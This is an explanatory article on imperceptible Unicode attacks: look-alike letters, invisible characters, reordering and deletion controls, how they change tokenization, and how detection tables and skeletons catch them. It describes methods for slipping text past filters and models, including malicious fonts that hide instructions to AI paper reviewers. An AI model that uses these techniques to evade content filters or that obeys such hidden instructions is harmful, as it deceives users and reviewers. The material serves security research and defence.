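# Imperceptible Unicode attacks: look-alike characters, invisible characters and reordering controls

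## How text is stored, drawn on screen and read by software

An imperceptible Unicode attack changes the characters stored in a text while leaving its appearance on screen the same or nearly the same. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, and almost all modern software relies on it. A computer can store the same visible word in many ways, so an attacker can choose a version that looks ordinary to a reader but that a program treats as something else. Boucher recounts in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024) that scammers have long used such tricks to disguise malware and evade spam filters. Researchers have since used them against machine translation, content moderation and web search.

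The mechanism is easiest to follow by tracing one word, such as "paypal", first from the disk to the screen and then from the disk into a program.

### Code points, bytes and glyphs

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode assigns each character a number, called its code point, which is written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, where the letters A to F stand for ten to fifteen). The small Latin a is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. The Unicode Consortium (2026), the non-profit that maintains the standard, released version 18.0 in September 2026, bringing the number of encoded characters to 172,808.

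Software must turn a code point into bytes before saving or sending it. A byte is eight binary digits and can be written as two hexadecimal digits. The usual method is UTF-8, which 97 percent of the ten million most visited websites used in 2021. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) sets out the procedure. Each code point takes one to four bytes, depending on its numerical value. The first binary digits of each byte are fixed and mark its place in the sequence, and the code point's own binary digits fill the rest.

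Code points up to U+007F, which include the unaccented English letters, take a single byte of the same value, so the Latin a becomes the byte 61 in hexadecimal. The Cyrillic а used in Russian looks just like it but has the code point U+0430, which is too large for one byte. In binary, this number is 10000110000, which has eleven digits. The two-byte pattern has room for exactly eleven, with five after the prefix 110 and six after the prefix 10. Filling them in gives 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal, which matches the Unicode Consortium's example for this letter.

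Now replace the first a of "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter:

| Displayed word | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| paypal (all Latin) | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | 70 61 79 70 61 6C |
| pаypal (first a Cyrillic) | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | 70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C |

The stored word has grown from six bytes to seven. On the screen hardly anything happens, and the reason lies in the renderer, the software that turns stored characters into shapes. It converts the bytes back into code points, looks up the character for each, carries out the instructions of any control characters, and draws a shape from the chosen font. That shape is the glyph. The Unicode Consortium's *Introduction* to the standard keeps the two notions strictly apart: a character is an abstract entity, such as "Latin capital letter A", and a glyph is the mark that represents it on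 screen or paper. Unicode does not prescribe glyphs. Font designers draw them, and they generally give the Latin and the Cyrillic a the same outline, since the two letters have the same form in print. (If the font has no Cyrillic letters at all, the renderer will often borrow one from another font, and the result can look slightly off.)

The renderer also determines the order of the glyphs. Text is stored in what Unicode calls logical order, roughly the order in which someone would type it. English and Russian both run from left to right, so a Cyrillic letter in an English word is displayed in its stored position. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so the first stored letter of a Hebrew word appears at its right-hand end. When a line mixes the two directions, the renderer orders the glyphs using the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which relies on a direction property that each character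 carries and on special control characters that can change the result.

### Many stored strings, one displayed string

All the attacks in this field work because many different stored strings can look the same on screen. A reader looking at the screen therefore cannot tell which bytes are stored.

Even a short word can be stored in many ways that look nearly the same. Cyrillic has look-alikes for p and y as well as a (its р and у, which stand for other sounds). Five of the six letters in "paypal" therefore have a substitute, which gives 2⁵ = 32 ways of storing the word. Invisible characters make the number unlimited, because a writer can insert as many as desired. The zero-width space, U+200B, for example, adds the three bytes E2 80 8B to the file but normally nothing to the display. Boucher prints a string that reads "123" but contains 100 characters, 97 of them invisible.

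Ordinary text can also look the same on screen but be stored differently. The letter é can be one code point, U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0065 U+0301. Yergeau warned in 2003 that such duplicates could have security consequences wherever software matches, indexes or searches text, such as when a system looks up a login name in its list of permitted users. The standard remedy for é is normalization, which rewrites equivalent sequences into one agreed form. Normalization doesn't convert the Cyrillic а to the Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

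### What programs do with the altered word

Most programs that process text work on the stored values and never draw the characters. Their simplest operation is to test whether two strings are equal. A program comparing the two versions of "paypal" byte by byte finds 70 in both, then 61 in one and D0 in the other, and reports a mismatch, because any difference makes the strings unequal. A filter that blocks messages containing the Latin word will let the altered one through unless it has cleaned the text beforehand.

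A search engine has the same difficulty because it relies on an index, a table that lists the pages on which each word occurs. The altered word has its own entry, so a page that contains only the altered spelling does not turn up in a search for the ordinary one. A query with hidden characters in it may match no entry. When Boucher searched Google for "The meaning of life", Google returned about 990 million results. The visually identical query with 250 invisible characters added returned none until Boucher reported the problem.

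Language models need a further step because they calculate with numbers. A component called the tokenizer cuts the text into units, or tokens, and looks each one up in a vocabulary, a list fixed in advance. Early systems gave every common word its own entry and replaced every other word with a single placeholder, the unknown token. The model therefore received the same placeholder for the altered "paypal", a typing error and a rare surname.

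Subword tokenization reduces the loss by also listing parts of words. In byte-pair encoding, the most familiar method, a developer starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins it into a new unit, and repeats this thousands of times. The tokenizer then splits a new word by applying the same joins in the same order. WordPiece, a related method, chooses joins by how much they improve a statistical fit to the sample. In its best-known use, Google's 2018 language model BERT, it splits a word by taking the longest listed piece from the left, then the longest piece that continues from there, and so on to the end. Boucher found one or the other of these methods in all five open-source models tested, which came from Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing company HuggingFace.

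Replacing one Latin letter with a Cyrillic look-alike can change how a tokenizer splits a word. Suppose byte-pair encoding has learned three joins, in this order: p with a, pa with y, and pa with l. The clean word starts as p, a, y, p, a, l. The first join gives pa, y, pa, l; the second gives pay, pa, l; and the third gives pay, pal, so the model receives two tokens. Now suppose the first a is replaced with a Cyrillic а. The first join still applies in the second half of the word, but not in the first, because a Latin p followed by a Cyrillic а is too rare in ordinary text for the tokenizer to have learned a join for it. Without pa in the first half, the second join can't apply either. The third join still forms pal, and the model receives four tokens: p, а, y and pal.

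| Tokenizer | Clean word | Altered word |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-word list | paypal | (unknown) |
| Byte-pair encoding, Cyrillic а listed | pay + pal | p + а + y + pal |
| Byte-pair encoding, Cyrillic а not listed | pay + pal | p + (unknown) + y + pal |
| WordPiece as in BERT, Cyrillic а not listed | pay + pal | (unknown) |
| Byte-pair encoding with byte fallback, Cyrillic а not listed | pay + pal | p + D0 + B0 + y + pal |

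The WordPiece row shows the greatest loss among the subword results because BERT's tokenizer replaces a whole word with an "unknown" token if any part of it matches no listed piece. One foreign letter therefore removes all six letters of the word from the model's input.

Many current tokenizers use byte fallback to avoid the unknown token. Their vocabulary contains an entry for each of the 256 possible byte values, and they represent any character without its own entry as its UTF-8 bytes, so no input is lost. Some tokenizers instead run byte-pair encoding on bytes from the start, with much the same effect. An altered word may still reach the model as, for example, five tokens instead of two, in a combination that was probably rare in its training data. Whether the model's output stays the same depends on how it was trained.

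### Adversarial examples and the four kinds of edit

An adversarial example is an input that makes a trained model produce a wrong output. The altered "paypal" was one for Google Translate, which translated it as the Russian for "father". Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition, where an attacker can change the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice. Letters can't be changed by such small amounts, so earlier attacks on language systems used misspellings, synonyms or paraphrases, in which a careful reader can notice something odd. An attacker can avoid this by changing the stored characters in ways that don't visibly alter the text on screen.

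Some attacks require knowledge of the model's internals, which lets the attacker calculate the most damaging change. A black-box attack uses only the system's outputs: the attacker submits a text, looks at the result, and adjusts the text. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, worked under this restriction, which is the realistic one for commercial services, whose owners do not publish their models. Their edits fall into four kinds:

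- Homoglyph substitution replaces a character with a different one that fonts draw the same way or almost the same way, as with the Cyrillic а.
- Invisible-character insertion adds valid characters, such as the zero-width space, that normally draw nothing and take up no width.
- Reordering stores the characters in a different order and adds bidirectional controls that make the renderer display them in the expected one.
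- Deletion inserts a surplus character together with a control such as backspace, so that some renderers erase the surplus character from the display while it remains in the stored text.

### Why Unicode contains look-alikes and invisible characters

Unicode tries to avoid duplicate characters within a script, but it encodes look-alike letters from different scripts separately. English, French and German share a single code point for the letter Y. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek each have their own small o, though most fonts show little or no difference between them. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, explains that these letters are separate because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already kept them apart. Merging look-alike letters would also make it harder to convert between capital and small letters. The capital Latin B and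 the capital Cyrillic В look alike, but their small forms are b and в, so a program that had only one code point for both capitals could not tell which small letter to produce.

Another group of look-alikes comes from older standards. Unicode was designed to replace hundreds of conflicting encodings, and organisations would probably not have adopted it if converting their files had erased distinctions between characters. Its designers therefore included characters they would otherwise have left out, such as the full-width letters of East Asian character sets, which are wider copies of ordinary Latin letters.

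Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, many of them in scripts that English-speaking programmers seldom meet. Thai and Khmer put no visible spaces between words, so the zero-width space marks where a line may break, as the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains. Persian letters normally connect, as in handwriting, and the zero-width non-joiner lets a writer keep two of them apart. Indic scripts use the same character and its counterpart, the zero-width joiner, to select particular letter forms. The soft hyphen marks a preferred place to divide a word. In lines that mix languages such as Arabic and English, the automatic ordering is occasionally illegible, and bidirectional controls can correct it.

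Backspace is one of 65 control codes that Unicode carried over from earlier standards. Unicode leaves the interpretation of most of these codes to each application, so a stored backspace can erase a letter in one program and do nothing in another.

Under its stability rules, the Unicode Consortium never removes a character or moves it to another code point, since either step would corrupt existing documents. It can only advise software makers on how to treat the ones used in these attacks. Variation selectors, for example, are invisible characters that choose between different forms of the character before them. After researchers showed that sequences of these selectors can be used to attack AI applications, the Consortium recommended in version 18.0 that software make non-standard uses of them visible.

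## What it means for an edit to be imperceptible

The same string can look ordinary in a web browser, show an empty box on an old phone, and lose its hidden characters when someone copies it from a PDF. Whether an edit is imperceptible therefore depends on where the text appears and who is looking at it.

### The definition and its hard cases

Boucher counts a change to the stored characters as imperceptible if a renderer that complies with the standard displays the altered string exactly as it displays the original, or if the display differs too slightly for the average reader to notice in common fonts. Boucher also suggests replacing the human reader in the second condition, either by requiring that a computer-vision model cannot distinguish images of the two strings or by setting a maximum pixel difference between the images.

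A zero-width non-joiner in an English sentence normally meets the first condition. In a Persian word, it can make a break between letters that any reader of the language would notice. The zero-width space can have a visible effect even in English, because it permits a line break. If "paypal" has one hidden in the middle, the word will look intact in most places, but at the edge of a narrow window the renderer may put "pay" on one line and "pal" on the next. Compliant renderers can also display the same text differently, because Unicode leaves so much to fonts and applications.

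Most look-alike letters have to rely on the second condition. In one of Boucher's examples, "I just can't believe where she was", the attack replaces j with the Greek letter ϳ (U+03F3), i with the Cyrillic і (U+0456) and h with the Cyrillic һ (U+04BB). Boucher's experiments don't show whether an average reader would miss all three, because they tested language models and search engines rather than people.

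How imperceptible an edit is also affects the perturbation budget, which is the number of edits the attacker may make. Boucher argues that this number is effectively unlimited, because edits to the encoding stay imperceptible however many there are. This is plausible for invisible characters, but each look-alike that differs slightly from the original gives the reader another chance to notice. If a reader had an independent 5 percent chance of spotting each substitution, five substitutions would all escape notice only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

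The pixel test comes from image research, where there is an accepted measure. As *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) notes, researchers there usually limit how far any single pixel may change. That transfers badly to black letters on a white page, where a pixel that changes at all tends to change completely. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, a system for finding look-alike domain names, counted the differing pixels instead. They drew each character as a 32 × 32 grid of ones and zeros and computed

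Δ = Σ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the two images and the sum runs over all 1,024 positions. They treated two characters as homoglyphs if Δ was 4 or less.

A count of changed pixels doesn't measure how noticeable the change is to a reader. Most of the look-alikes that Suzuki and colleagues found for the letter o were accented forms, which add only a few pixels but which a reader of French or Vietnamese would probably notice at once. In a whole line of text, the count can also be high when nobody sees anything wrong, because a substitute letter one pixel wider than the original pushes everything after it to the right and changes hundreds of pixels. A vision model could avoid both errors, but only if its similarity scores match people's judgments, which is the goal of researchers who build learned measures of glyph similarity.

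### Fonts and renderers

No font covers all of Unicode. If neither the chosen font nor any substitute has a glyph for a character, most systems draw a box or a question mark in its place. Boucher gives the example of Linear B, an ancient Greek script that fonts for modern English are unlikely to include. A character without a glyph is therefore not invisible, and usually attracts attention. Whether an invisible character stays invisible also depends on the font to some extent, because a designer could make a zero-width space display as its code point number, though few do.

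Homoglyphs vary more from font to font. The capital I and the small l are nearly identical in many sans-serif fonts, while fonts made for programmers usually keep them well apart. Italics can also change the resemblance. The upright Cyrillic т resembles a small capital T, but its italic form looks like a Latin m in many fonts. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models process altered source code, used only the characters that Unicode lists as intended to share a glyph. It left out the longer list of commonly confused characters on the grounds that their similarity is subjective and depends on the font.

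Boucher chose GNU Unifont, a free font, as a fixed reference for deciding which characters count as visible, because it covers an unusually large part of Unicode, comes with common operating systems and looks similar to other common fonts. Those reasons are sensible, and a fixed font lets others repeat the work. But Unifont draws its characters on a grid of at most 16 × 16 pixels, which leaves little room for the small differences in curve and stroke that a modern screen font displays. Suzuki and colleagues used the same font and left other fonts to future work. Two of the main sources on the subject therefore rely on a font that few people read their email in, and leave italics, proportional fonts and the substitute fonts of phones untested.

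Whether reordering and deletion are imperceptible depends on the program that displays the text, not on the font, because no glyph is involved. For example, a terminal will usually carry out a stored backspace, but a web browser will not. Bidirectional controls work more consistently, although programs differ in how they handle some sequences. Boucher's method for generating reorderings was tested on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's browser. Some programs deliberately reveal the edit. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), which uses homoglyphs to disguise an author's writing style, acknowledges that most readers miss them but that some environments expose them by displaying the Unicode values.

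### How many characters are invisible?

Estimates of how many invisible characters are usable differ a good deal. Boucher's attacks used three. *Fall of Giants* (2021), an earlier study of attacks on commercial text-analysis services, identified 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could use. Li, Eichler and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2026). They needed as many invisible characters as possible to hide marks in documents, so that an owner could later find out whether someone had trained a language model on those documents.

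They took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" characters and displayed each in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table). They rejected any that appeared as a visible glyph, such as the Arabic number sign U+0600, and any that changed the layout, such as the right-to-left override U+202E. This left 130 characters. For their main experiments they also dropped nine remaining bidirectional characters, leaving 121.

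The number 130 depends on the three settings. Li and colleagues warn that "invisibility may be context-dependent" and that some of the 130 may produce glyphs or gaps in certain browsers and editors. The left-to-right override U+202D, for instance, does nothing in English text but can rearrange a line of Hebrew. The test also missed some candidates, such as variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks.

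### Do readers notice?

Few human studies have examined imperceptibility, and the best of them concern domain names. One reason is that human checks are slow and expensive. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that researchers therefore rely on substitute measures, which are less satisfactory for text than for images.

The largest study, *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (Thao, Sawaya and colleagues, 2019), showed 18 domain names to 2,067 internet users in Japan, who judged whether each was safe and gave a reason. Eleven of the names imitated those of well-known brands and seven were genuine. The researchers scored each imitation's resemblance to the real name with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They then read the reasons to separate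 people who had seen the difference from people who had guessed. The table gives the results for six of the imitations.

| Imitation | Similarity score | Called it safe | Called it unsafe, valid reason | Called it unsafe, wrong or unclear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google.com, identical in appearance | 1.000 | 69.3% | 0% | 30.7% |
| paypal.com, identical in appearance | 1.000 | 36.6% | 0% | 63.4% |
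| booking.com, with a look-alike g | 0.999 | 36.5% | 0.2% | 63.3% |
| amazon.com, slightly different in appearance | 0.994 | 23.9% | 22.7% | 53.3% |
| paypâl.com | 0.993 | 8.3% | 17.1% | 74.6% |
| faeceb0ok.com | 0.845 | 11.1% | 22.8% | 66.1% |

As expected, nobody gave a valid reason for rejecting an imitation that looked identical. The booking.com case is more informative because there was a real difference on the screen, and only four of 2,067 people could point to it. This is good evidence that the second condition in Boucher's definition can be met.

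The last column shows why the reasons matter. On average, 86 percent of participants called the genuine domains unsafe, so the 63 percent who said the same of a fake paypal.com that looked exactly like the real one can't be assumed to have detected it. Participants had been asked to judge safety, so they were presumably more alert than someone glancing at a link in an email.

The study's results also cast doubt on image similarity as a substitute for human judgment. Five imitations had similarity scores between 0.993 and 0.996, yet the share of people who thought them safe ranged from 8 to 24 percent. The badly misspelled faeceb0ok.com fooled slightly more people than paypâl.com, despite a much lower score.

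Participants who knew more about computer security were better at spotting each of the seven imitations with visible differences, but a job or degree in computing had no clear effect. Participants who knew only Japanese did worse on paypâl.com and expedîa.com, perhaps because a circumflex means little to someone who has never studied a language that uses it. That result did not hold for the other five, and Thao and colleagues left it out of their final list of factors.

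Suzuki and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare pairs of single characters side by side and rate them from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). After excluding careless participants, they had 900 usable ratings of 180 pairs from ten people. The average was 3.57 for pairs that differed by four pixels and 2.57 for pairs that differed by five, so they set the threshold at four. In a second experiment, participants rated some of the characters on Unicode's own list of confusables, including supposed look-alikes for u and y, as very distinct. These side-by-side comparisons are stricter than ordinary reading, where people rarely have the original next to the message and the surrounding word helps them see the expected letter.

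Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) tested the look-alike domain names that matter most in practice, those that browsers' safeguards fail to catch, in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*. They found that these names were still highly deceptive to users.

Several other studies that might seem relevant did not test whether readers notice an edit. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025), 15 participants each rated 200 texts for grammar, correctness, fluency and overall quality on a scale from 0 to 3. The paper treats the scores as evidence of "visual imperceptibility", but a person can find a text fluent and still notice an odd letter in it. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* asked people which of two altered words was easier to read, but a word can be easy to read even when the alteration is obvious. The claim that readers do not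 notice homoglyphs in running text therefore rests mostly on how the letters look and on what people did with domain names.

### Surviving the journey

An imperceptible edit is useless to an attacker if it is lost before it reaches its target. It may pass through a clipboard, a web form, a messaging service and a database, and any of them can drop or convert characters. A form may accept only certain letters, and an old database may have no codes for Cyrillic letters and store question marks instead.

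Li and colleagues followed their 130 characters through a number of these steps:

| Step | Characters recovered, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Posting on Reddit, LinkedIn, Wikipedia or GitHub, then copying | 130 |
| Saving as a PDF in the font DejaVu Sans, then extracting the text by program | 20 |
| Copying from that PDF in Chrome | 19 |
| Copying from that PDF in Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| Copying from that PDF in Firefox | 0 |
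| Typing into the chatbots DeepSeek or Le Chat, which repeat the text | 130 |
| Typing into ChatGPT, which repeats the text | 32 |

Websites preserved all the characters, although Reddit and LinkedIn wrote some or all of them as codes in the page source. PDFs lost most of them, and the font again made a difference. Only two characters survived when the font was Helvetica instead of DejaVu Sans. The chatbot results are harder to interpret because a character missing from ChatGPT's reply could have been lost before or after the model read it.

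Whether an edit survives copying and pasting also depends on the kind of edit. A homoglyph is an ordinary letter, so most programs copy it like any other. Deletions are the least likely to survive because, as Boucher notes, most systems do not copy the erased text to the clipboard. An attacker who uses deletions generally has to send the stored characters directly to the model rather than rely on a victim to copy and paste them.

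### Misspellings and malicious fonts

Misspellings also make a program read a word differently, but the change is visible. In tests of *TextBugger* (2018), an attack that plants small errors in text, human readers gave 94.9 percent of the altered texts their original label, so the meaning had survived. When readers looked for the errors, they found insertions most easily and often spotted a zero in place of the letter o, but seldom a 1 in place of an l. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) nevertheless describes both homoglyphs and common misspellings as relatively imperceptible. A reader who sees a common misspelling assumes that the writer was careless, but finding a Cyrillic letter in an English word is good reason to suspect a trick.

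Unlike an imperceptible edit, a malicious font changes how the text looks and leaves the stored characters alone. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious font as one that maps one or more codes to glyphs that do not belong to them, so that the code for "a" might appear on screen as "b". *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used the method to test AI systems that review scientific papers. The researchers stored an instruction to the AI in ordinary letters and altered the font's lookup table so that human readers saw something harmless, such as a copyright notice.

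The two attacks require different checks. Searching for suspicious code points won't detect a malicious font, because every character in the text is a normal letter. Pasting that text into a program that uses its own font reveals the hidden message, but a Cyrillic а will usually still look like a Latin one. The font attack also requires the attacker to supply the font, which is possible in a PDF or on a web page but not in a search box or a plain-text message.

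## Look-alike characters and how they are detected

A program that searches English words for stray Cyrillic letters would catch a Cyrillic homoglyph in "paypal". It would miss the homoglyph in "paypaI", which ends in a capital I instead of a small l, because both are ordinary English letters. Detecting that swap requires a different check. Boucher and colleagues recount that scammers used this spelling in July 2000 to trick people into giving away their PayPal passwords.

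### Kinds of homoglyph

The best-known homoglyphs belong to different scripts. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, counts 21 pairs of letters that have the same name and case in two of the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic scripts, such as the Latin and Cyrillic a. Other pairs, such as the Latin p and the Cyrillic р, share only a shape. Characters outside these three scripts can also look alike. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of 工 (U+5DE5), a Chinese character also used in Japanese, and エ (U+30A8), a Japanese phonetic letter.

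Two characters in the same script can look alike, as capital I and small l do. M3AAWG's *Unicode abuse overview and tutorial*, published by an industry group that works against online abuse, gives the Chinese characters 歲 (U+6B72) and 歳 (U+6B73) as an example. They are the Korean and Japanese forms of one character.

Styled variants are copies of ordinary letters in another design, such as the full-width ａ or Unicode's bold mathematical letters. Unicode classes them as compatibility equivalents of the plain letters. *Data interference* (2025), which examines how emojis and homoglyphs distort language research, explains that compatibility equivalents share an abstract meaning but can look or behave differently. Canonical equivalents, such as the two ways of storing é, should always look the same. The normalization form NFKC resolves both kinds of equivalence, so it turns a full-width ａ into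 a plain one.

A sequence of characters can also resemble a single character. In many sans-serif fonts, r followed by n looks like m. Unicode has single characters that contain two letters, such as the Croatian ǉ (U+01C9), which looks like l followed by j.

### Why likeness is not transitive

Character A can look like B, and B like C, without A looking like C, so visual similarity is not transitive. Suppose two characters count as homoglyphs when they differ by at most four pixels, the limit that Suzuki and colleagues chose. If B differs from A in four pixels and C differs from B in four others, A and C differ in eight pixels, twice the limit, and a longer chain can connect characters that nobody would confuse.

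Detection would take much less computation if likeness were transitive. Every character would then belong to exactly one group of look-alikes, and a program could replace each character with its group's representative and test whether the results were equal. Without transitivity, the program has to score the likeness of each pair of characters.

The Unicode Consortium chose the less demanding method and accepts some odd results. For example, most readers can tell the ordinary i from the Turkish dotless ı, but the Consortium's data treat the two as equivalent because they look the same with an acute accent, which replaces the dot on the i.

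### The official table and the skeleton

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, sets out this method. The current version, 18.0.0, dates from August 2026. The standard covers identifiers, strings such as domain names, usernames and variable names in programs that each refer to one particular thing.

The main data file, confusables.txt, assigns each listed character a prototype, the character or sequence that represents its group of look-alikes. For example, it maps the Cyrillic с (0441) to the Latin c (0063). The file maps about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the developer paultendo.

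The Unicode Consortium gathered candidate look-alikes from contributors, who ran programs over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and from volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The editors examined the candidates in common fonts and removed pairs that always looked distinct at ordinary sizes. They then added pairs to make the relation transitive. For example, the Coptic letter ⲥ maps to the Latin c because it resembles a Greek form of sigma that in turn resembles c.

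A narrower file, intentional.txt, lists characters that the designer of a harmonized typeface would probably draw identically. Boucher and colleagues took the homoglyphs for their attacks from this list, so their edits are more likely to be imperceptible than edits drawn from the full table.

The procedure for comparing two strings reduces each to a skeleton in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, a normalization form that splits é into e and a separate accent.
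2. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable in display, such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character without an entry is its own prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The table works through "paypal" and the version with a Cyrillic first a.

| Step | All Latin | First a Cyrillic |
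|---|---|---|
| Stored string | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0430 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| 1. Convert to NFD | no change | no change |
| 2. Delete ignorable characters | no change | no change |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | no change | 0430 becomes 0061 |
| 4. Convert to NFD | no change | no change |
| Skeleton | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C |

The skeletons match, so the strings are confusable. A version with a zero-width space in the middle gives the same skeleton because step 2 deletes the space. The string "paypa1", with the digit 1, also gives the same skeleton because the prototype of 1 is the small l. The string "paypál", with an accent on the second a, does not match because none of the four steps removes the accent.

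A prototype can contain more than one character, so the method can match a single character to a sequence. The prototype of œ is o followed by e, so "œ" and "oe" have the same skeleton. Similarly, "m" and "rn" have the same skeleton if the prototype of m is r followed by n. However, the data can't represent a likeness between two sequences. For example, the Tamil word *shri* has two spellings that some very common platforms draw identically, even though they begin with different letters that don't normally look alike.

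A skeleton is useful only for comparison. The Consortium warns against displaying it or using it as a normalized form of the text. Step 3, for example, would turn the number 11 into "ll". In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo gives another example, the old long s (ſ), which the table maps to f because of its shape, while NFKC maps it to s because of its meaning. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a system that stores them must recompute them after an update.

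The four steps keep characters in stored order, which is not enough for text with right-to-left letters. For such text, the Consortium defines a fuller procedure called bidiSkeleton. The program first puts the characters into display order, moves each accent back to its place after its letter, and replaces any bracket or similar sign that the renderer would mirror with its mirror image. It then carries out the four steps.

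In the Consortium's example, one string contains a Latin A, the digit 1, a less-than sign and a dotted Hebrew letter, in that order. The other contains a Greek capital alpha, the Hebrew letter with a slightly different dot, a greater-than sign and the digit 1. In a left-to-right paragraph the two look alike, because the renderer reverses the last three items of the second string and mirrors the greater-than sign, and their skeletons are equal. In a right-to-left paragraph the same strings look different, so the program needs the direction of the surrounding text. If the direction is unknown, the program assumes left to right. Reordering doesn't change a word like "paypal".

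### Mixed scripts and restriction levels

A skeleton comparison needs two strings. When a program has only one, it can check that string for an unusual mixture of scripts.

Unicode lists the set of scripts in which each character appears. A detection program checks whether the sets for all the characters in a string share a script. All six letters of "Circle" belong to Latin, so the string counts as single-script. If some of them are replaced with Cyrillic look-alikes, the sets have no script in common and the string counts as mixed-script. Digits and most punctuation are compatible with every script, so "Circ1e", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, still counts as single-script. Japanese ordinarily combines three scripts, so the Unicode Consortium adds entries for whole writing systems like it to keep normal text from being counted as mixed-script.

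These sets lead to three classes of confusable strings:

- Single-script confusables have a script in common, such as the Croatian word "ljeto" spelled with two letters at the start or with the single character ǉ.
- Mixed-script confusables have no script in common, such as "paypal" and its partly Cyrillic copy.
- Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string uses only one script, such as the Latin "scope" and the Cyrillic "ѕсоре".

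The all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" passes any test for mixed scripts, although it is likely to be an imitation if it turns up among English names.

The Consortium defines six restriction levels, from strictest to loosest. Each level allows everything the stricter ones allow. The examples assume the system uses the Consortium's list of characters approved for identifiers.

| Level | What it adds | Example |
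|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Unaccented English letters, digits and basic signs | paypal; paypaI with a capital I |
| 2. Single Script | Any one script | ѕсоре, all Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with the scripts of Japanese, Korean or Chinese | Tシャツ ("T-shirt" in Japanese) |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Thai |
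| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | pаypal with a Cyrillic а; Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the approved list | paypal with a zero-width space |

Cyrillic and Greek get stricter treatment because they share so many letters with Latin. M3AAWG says a name in natural language is unlikely to switch between Latin and Cyrillic, and gives the example "Ьank", which begins with the Cyrillic soft sign. Web browsers apply related rules to domain names. Two of the imitations in the table, the capital I and the all-Cyrillic word, still pass at level 2, so a script check cannot replace the table of confusables.

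### Measuring likeness by computer

People have to keep extending a hand-compiled table of look-alikes because Unicode gains characters every year. Researchers have therefore tried to find look-alikes automatically. They draw each character in a font, calculate the distance between each pair of images, and accept every pair whose distance is below a threshold.

The distance can come from the pixels themselves or from a neural network. A network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that records its visual features. Researchers often compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

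cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the images become less alike.

Boucher and colleagues used VGG16, an image-recognition network, to convert all the glyphs in GNU Unifont into embeddings, which they then grouped with clustering algorithms. When well tuned, the algorithms produced groups similar to the Unicode Consortium's, but they used the official data in their attacks so that others could repeat them. They offered the clustering as an illustration and did not count new look-alike pairs. In *Deep Confusables*, a 2019 talk at the HITB security conference, the speakers had already used VGG16 to build a dictionary of look-alikes for attackers and testers. An attacker with a suitable font is therefore not limited to the Consortium's published table.

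#### Counting pixels

Suzuki and colleagues built their table, SimChar, by counting the pixels that differ between characters. They compared every pair of the 52,457 characters that are in Unifont and allowed in domain names. There were about 1.4 billion pairs, and the comparison took 10.9 hours on one server. After they dropped characters with fewer than ten black pixels, they had about 13,200 look-alike pairs, only 127 of which were also in the Consortium's table. SimChar lists 26 look-alikes for lowercase e, while the Consortium's table lists three that are allowed in domain names.

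Much of this gain lies outside the Latin alphabet. Korean syllables account for 8,787 of SimChar's 12,686 characters, or 69 percent.

Crowd workers rated samples from both tables on the five-point scale, and the median was 4 ("confusing") for each. The mean was above 4 for SimChar and below 4 for the Consortium's table. But all the rated pairs involved lowercase Latin letters, so the ratings don't measure whether Korean readers would confuse the syllables that make up most of SimChar.

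#### Training a network to recognize look-alikes

Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, trained a network to identify look-alike characters. They doubted that the known homoglyphs were representative, so they relied on the fact that two characters picked at random almost never look alike. For each training step, they chose two images of one character, often in different fonts, and an image of another character. They shifted and distorted the images slightly for variety. They trained the network to give the first two images similar embeddings and the third a different one. Face recognition researchers use the same technique to match photographs of one person.

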